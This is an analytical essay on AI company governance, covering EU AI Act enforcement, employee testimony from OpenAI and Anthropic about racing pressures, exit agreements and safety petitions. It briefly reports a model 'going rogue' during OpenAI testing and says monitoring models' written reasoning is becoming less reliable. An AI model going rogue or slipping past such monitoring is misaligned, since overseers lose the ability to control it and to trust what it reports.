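The EU's rules on whistleblowers have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect workers who report to their employer or to the authorities, and in some cases those who go to the press. If a worker suffers after making a report, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. The rules are broader than California's because they don't depend on the employee's job. But most employees of OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States, where an EU law may not be much help to someone who has lost a job.

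### The EU's power to intervene

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate companies that sell general-purpose AI models in the EU without waiting for a whistleblower. It can demand documents, test the models itself, and order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model.

The largest fine, 3 per cent of yearly sales, would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its recent revenue. That is slightly less than the company would lose if a delayed model reduced its sales by a tenth for four months. A company that considered only money might therefore risk the fine, especially if it thought the Commission probably wouldn't discover the problem. Losing access to European customers would be far more expensive. The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic could show whether it is willing to use that threat, but by early December 2026 it had only asked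 for information.

The Commission can impose an order of this kind on every company that sells in Europe, which no trust or board can do. Fried and Reiter warned that if guardians at one company give up a profitable but dangerous opportunity, companies without guardians will rush to take it. If all of them face the same requirement, a careful company would not have to give up the European market to a careless rival. The Commission can't do the same for a race to build models that companies use only internally, which may fall outside the AI Act.

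## What employees and former employees report

Boards, auditors and regulators depend partly on staff to learn what happens inside a company. Some OpenAI and Anthropic employees have also explained publicly how they and their colleagues justify the work to themselves, which official documents rarely record.

### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and rose to lead a team that built research infrastructure. He resigned in the summer of 2026, partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, doesn't accuse anyone of greed. He thinks that Anthropic hires altruistic people and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cares deeply about the world. His worry is about where good intentions can lead:

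1. Staff believe that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, so keeping it ahead seems altruistic.
2. Any safety measure that might make Anthropic fall behind then seems to have a moral cost, which makes it easier to give up.
3. Distrust of rivals is a large part of the case for pushing the frontier. Staff who came to think better of those rivals would find their own work harder to defend, so they have a reason to keep thinking badly of them.

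How much risk staff can justify taking depends heavily on how dangerous they think their rivals are. Suppose two companies are equally likely to win a race. Staff at one of them put the risk of disaster at 10 per cent if they win and 40 per cent if the rival does, or 25 per cent overall. A shortcut would raise their chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent. Even if it also raised the risk from their own win to just under 20 per cent, they could still believe that taking it made the world safer. If they put the rival's risk at 20 per cent instead of 40, the limit would fall to about 13 per cent.

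Staff at the rival company may reason the same way. Suppose each company's staff are right about their own risk but wrong about the other's, and both take shortcuts that raise their risk to 19 per cent. Neither company gains a lead, and the danger nearly doubles. High enmity has the same effect in the race models, although here the effect comes entirely from people trying to protect the world.

Zarkesh supported his argument with Anthropic's history. At first the company was unsure whether to do research that made models more capable. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually, he wrote, it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as desirable. He also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be for any decision that might let rivals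 get ahead.

Ordinary commercial pressure could have produced the same history, with staff finding the altruistic reasons afterwards. Decisions in which revenue and technical leadership conflicted could help distinguish the two explanations. If Zarkesh is right, Anthropic should be more willing to give up revenue than its lead.

Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly (IT之家, *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, 2026). That belief was convenient for them, but OpenAI's treatment of its superalignment team gave it some support. Still, people who distrust a rival's leaders can fail to see how much its staff agree with them. During a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Amodei wrote a memo accusing Sam Altman of "dictator-style praise to Trump". Critics pointed out that many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position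 on safety (Fortune, 2026). Amodei apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

Zarkesh found it very uncomfortable to consider that work he was proud of might have done harm. Even while questioning Anthropic's effect on the world, he didn't see how motivated his reasoning was until he left and talked to hundreds of people outside the company. This kind of bias is hard to detect from inside because intelligent, kind colleagues share it.

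### Amodei's case for a race to the top

The best reply to Zarkesh is that Anthropic can lead a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes three ways a careful company can improve the industry. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented recruits, so rivals have to match those practices. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry.

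His example comes from hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei published this the day before Zarkesh's letter became public, so he wasn't answering it. Zarkesh, however, added a reply to Amodei, saying that it was hard to lead by example after alienating the people you wanted to influence, according to IT之家. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) also treats lack of trust between companies as the centre of his case.

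This objection doesn't work well against Amodei's hiring example, because a company that loses recruits has a reason to copy the practice that attracted them, even if its leaders can't stand Anthropic. But rivals will copy a practice only while doing so hurts them less than losing the recruits. They might publish longer safety reports to compete for recruits, but they are much less likely to delay a valuable model for months.

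Trust matters especially for an agreement on pacing. Zarkesh expects each company to prefer rules that suit its own position, and no measure of progress is close to perfect. Outside evaluators could check those measurements, but companies would still have to trust one another to respect the spirit of the agreement where its wording was unclear.

OpenAI had recently published figures on how well its base models predict text, which are among the industry's most closely guarded secrets. Zarkesh called this an "olive branch", though he accepted that OpenAI might also expect to benefit from rules based on such figures. He complained that Amodei's essay gave the disclosure a single sentence. He warned that if Anthropic's staff find good arguments against every proposed way of pacing, even they may struggle to tell whether those arguments are about safety or staying ahead.

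Amodei admits to a conflict within his own strategy, because a leading company has more power to pull others up but also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. Zarkesh thinks the acceleration has been too great, because Anthropic pushed the frontier, put pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helped Chinese developers who trained their models on Claude's answers. In a footnote, Amodei adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. That weakens the case for leading, since a company slightly behind might keep much of its influence while accelerating the field less.

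Neither of them can measure what would have happened without Anthropic. Rivals copied its first safety framework, but they might have written their own eventually. Its money and researchers might also have gone to another company that moved just as fast.

Zarkesh praised Anthropic's alignment research, its work with politicians, and its decisions to let outside evaluators work inside the company and to delay its next large training run. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to work such as alignment.

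*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and that six weeks is very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is therefore better evidence of concern than the pauses that followed the summer's break-ins. It also counts against the strongest version of Zarkesh's argument, in which Anthropic's staff can always find a reason not to lose ground. But those break-ins had been public for four months, and a model that starts training six weeks late need not reach customers six weeks late.

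### Leo Gao's account of OpenAI

In his 2025 comments on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao guessed that the vast majority of his colleagues did not treat extinction from AI as a serious possibility, and that most probably didn't take human-level AI seriously either.

| What Gao reported | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Worried people refuse to join, or leave under stress | Supports the structural explanation, through selection |
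| Promotions and resources go to work that is obviously useful to the company | Supports the structural explanation, through rewards |
| Most staff don't take extinction seriously | Supports the view that employees don't share the concern |
| Keeping teams apart explains little of the lack of worry | Counts against structural secrecy as a main cause |
| The company rarely, if ever, dismisses people for worrying about extinction | Counts against the idea that leaders silence dissent by firing people |
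| Many senior staff no longer work for financial gain | Counts against pay as the main cause |

Rewards at OpenAI affected safety research as well as products. According to Gao, alignment projects got a large boost if their supporters could argue that they would make models more capable or prevent an embarrassing failure in a current product. As a result, many researchers worked on aligning the next model to be released and described this as alignment in general. This closely matches what the multitask model predicts. But Gao sympathized with the company, because a firm that didn't put its resources into useful work would fail. He thought the same preference for useful work also held back abstract capabilities research.

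Another commenter was astonished that OpenAI's leaders warned of extinction while most of their staff were unconcerned, and wondered whether discussing the subject was taboo. Gao replied that this wasn't strange, because for most people a job is just a job, and the average Amazon employee probably has no strong opinion about delivery drones. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, and recruits from Google and Amazon brought their old employers' cultures with them. At that rate, at most an eighth of the staff would have been at the company three years earlier.

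A third participant thought OpenAI was a special case, because many early employees did have strong opinions about AI risk. If those people left and others like them never applied, the shortage of worried staff resulted from how the company had changed.

Gao may also have underestimated how many of his colleagues were worried. Suppose 40 per cent of employees are worried but only a quarter of those mention it at work. Everyone else would hear worries from 10 per cent of employees and might conclude that hardly anyone cared. He was writing before the break-ins of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

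### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on AI training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought neither company was acting responsibly, but for different reasons. He said OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

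On this account, the two companies took similar risks for different reasons. Lack of concern would explain more of the risk-taking at OpenAI, as Gao also thought. At Anthropic, people would have knowingly accepted the danger for the altruistic reasons Zarkesh later described. If so, teaching OpenAI's staff more about the risks might only lead them to race for Anthropic's reasons.

Two senior employees still at Anthropic backed parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, confirmed that staff sincerely believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10 per cent. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less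 responsible competitors.

Hubinger's admission also shows a limit of the race to the top. If every rival copied Anthropic's practices, the industry would be more careful but still have no plan for superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026) made a similar point in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He thought Anthropic looked great to people who believe its approach can solve the problems, and rather grim to those who think the problems go well beyond it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also complained that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it.

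Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If this is true, ignorance at the top can't explain why the companies take risks, and it becomes more likely that their leaders take them knowingly. Marks's claim also doesn't fit the theory that companies promote optimists. However, early employees may be both more senior and more worried because they joined when few people other than AI safety enthusiasts had heard of the company. Comparing people who joined in the same year would show whether promotion favours the worried or the optimistic.

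### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

Mrinank Sharma, an Anthropic safety researcher who had built defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, left on 9 February 2026. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he praised his colleagues' kindness and sincerity. But he said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself and at Anthropic, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

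The letter fits the structural explanation, since Sharma described good people under pressure and blamed nobody. But he named no decision that the pressure had changed. He also wrote about several global crises besides AI and about wanting to study poetry, so his complaint about Anthropic was only part of his reason for leaving. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause about two weeks later, but the letter doesn't mention this, and the timing may be a coincidence.

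Sharma had described the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one about strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through transparency and accountability. He wanted to publish them, but confidentiality agreements prevented him. A document written for colleagues before he resigned would be better evidence than a farewell letter, because he wrote it to change something at the company and they could have corrected any mistakes.

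### Trial and error

David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026, criticized the company's way of working. He wrote in his *Atlantic* essay that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but that its failures were becoming more dangerous as its models became more capable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he cited as an example the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

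Trial and error is a good way to learn when every failure is small. Suppose a company finds 20 hidden flaws by letting each one cause a failure and then fixing it. If each failure costs $1 million, the company learns a great deal for $20 million. But if each failure has a 1 per cent chance of becoming an irreversible catastrophe, equally skilled staff using the same method have about an 18 per cent chance of causing at least one.

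Robinson's argument supports a structural explanation, in which a company keeps a once-useful habit after conditions have changed. OpenAI's leaders also defend the practice openly, so they have chosen to continue it. Whether they chose knowingly depends on how bad they think the worst failure could be.

In *An Alien Mind*, published a month earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) calls the company's large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise its researchers. He sees no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it has learned to new situations, and doubts that people will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. This makes Robinson's warning more worrying, but also harder to act on. AI researchers often have to build a model to find out how it behaves, whereas engineers can design a nuclear plant using physics they understand.

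OpenAI has mainly checked its models by reading their written reasoning, and Pachocki reported that the company could rely on this less and less. He thought no company had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until governments, auditors or international bodies could enforce shared safety standards.

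Yet Pachocki wrote that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He stressed that he wasn't claiming greatly accelerating AI research was the right collective choice. On the day he published the essay, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Nine days earlier, according to Nolan, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

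Pachocki is describing a collective action problem from the inside. His account shows that at least one of OpenAI's most senior leaders knows the danger. It supports the structural explanation for the industry's behavior, but it also supports the view that OpenAI is making a knowing choice. He gave another reason to hurry, that the world will need powerful AI to defend itself against other AI, but warned that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". A company could check whether it is heeding that warning by measuring how much of its new models' work is defensive.

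### Exit agreements and open letters

Until 2024, OpenAI strongly discouraged former employees from speaking about the company. Vox reported in May of that year that people leaving the company had to sign an agreement never to criticise it, or risk losing equity that had already vested. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to give up shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

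Altman said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that gave OpenAI similar powers and bore his signature. A chief executive may sign papers he hasn't read, so the signature shows only that he had the chance to know. But someone wrote the terms, and their purpose was clear. OpenAI dropped them and released most former employees from their promises. Two months later Anthropic, which had used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

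In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still worked there all signed anonymously.

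| Letter | Signatories | Addressed to | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 employees | OpenAI's directors | Resign, or staff may leave for Microsoft |
| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | 13 current and former employees | AI companies | Let staff speak about risks |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,324 by 2 August | The US government | Support joint work on ways to slow AI |

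The number of signatures partly reflects how safe it was to sign. In 2023 OpenAI's staff were supporting their chief executive, and in 2026 Amodei had signed the petition himself. The 13 people who signed *A Right to Warn* had no such protection, and they wanted their employers to give up power over them. The 2026 petition had a hundred times as many signatures, but the number of worried people may not have grown as much.

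The petition also committed its signatories to very little, since nobody had to promise to stop work if the government refused. Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports that the signatories apparently included Coxon, Pachocki and Amodei. Within six weeks Coxon had resigned, while Pachocki was still directing OpenAI's research and Amodei was still running Anthropic. But a public list can help with coordination, because each signatory can see which colleagues and competitors share at least some of their concern. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) took the petition as a sign that Anthropic's main worry had spread to rival companies.

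### How far to trust the testimony

People who resign and then write about it are an unusual group. Suppose a tenth of a company's 5,000 employees think it is reckless, and one in 50 of these critics resigns publicly, compared with one in 1,000 of the other employees. The public will then hear from ten critics and four or five others. About 70 per cent of the public resignations will come from critics, although critics make up only 10 per cent of the staff.

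Staff who remain have the opposite bias. Most own equity, and they can't publish confidential documents. They also have to believe their work is defensible or live with the thought that it isn't. In their accounts, Amodei and Pachocki defend a strategy that their careers depend on. Hubinger's and Marks's criticisms of their own company deserve more weight, because both probably had something to lose by speaking. Zarkesh may also still own Anthropic shares, in which case his letter could have cost him money.

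Coxon, Zarkesh, Marks and Pachocki, a group that includes both current and former employees, all say that competition helps keep companies building at the frontier, although they disagree about whether it is a good reason to do so. People with such different interests are unlikely to have invented this explanation separately, but they could have learned it from one another, since Coxon, Zarkesh and Marks all worked at Anthropic. The reasons people sincerely give may also differ from their actual motives.

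Surveys could correct some of these biases, but the best-known ones did not sample the staff of frontier AI companies. For its 2022 survey, AI Impacts invited about 4,300 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and about 17 per cent responded. Many respondents worked at universities and had no part in building frontier models. Nolan noted that the typical respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe when asked specifically about losing control of AI.

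*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) surveyed experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 92 invited, 51 responded. Respondents from AI companies agreed with the proposed safety practices slightly more, on average, than the others did. But the researchers had chosen leading experts, many of whom worked on safety or policy. They also asked what companies should do, so an employee's support for a practice doesn't show that their company follows it.

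A random sample of 400 employees at one company would be enough to estimate the share who are concerned to within about five percentage points, if nearly everyone answered. An outside body would have to run the survey anonymously and ask employees how senior they are, when they joined and whether they have sold their shares. It could also ask them to guess what their colleagues think, which would show whether Gao was right about OpenAI or had heard too little from worried colleagues who kept quiet.
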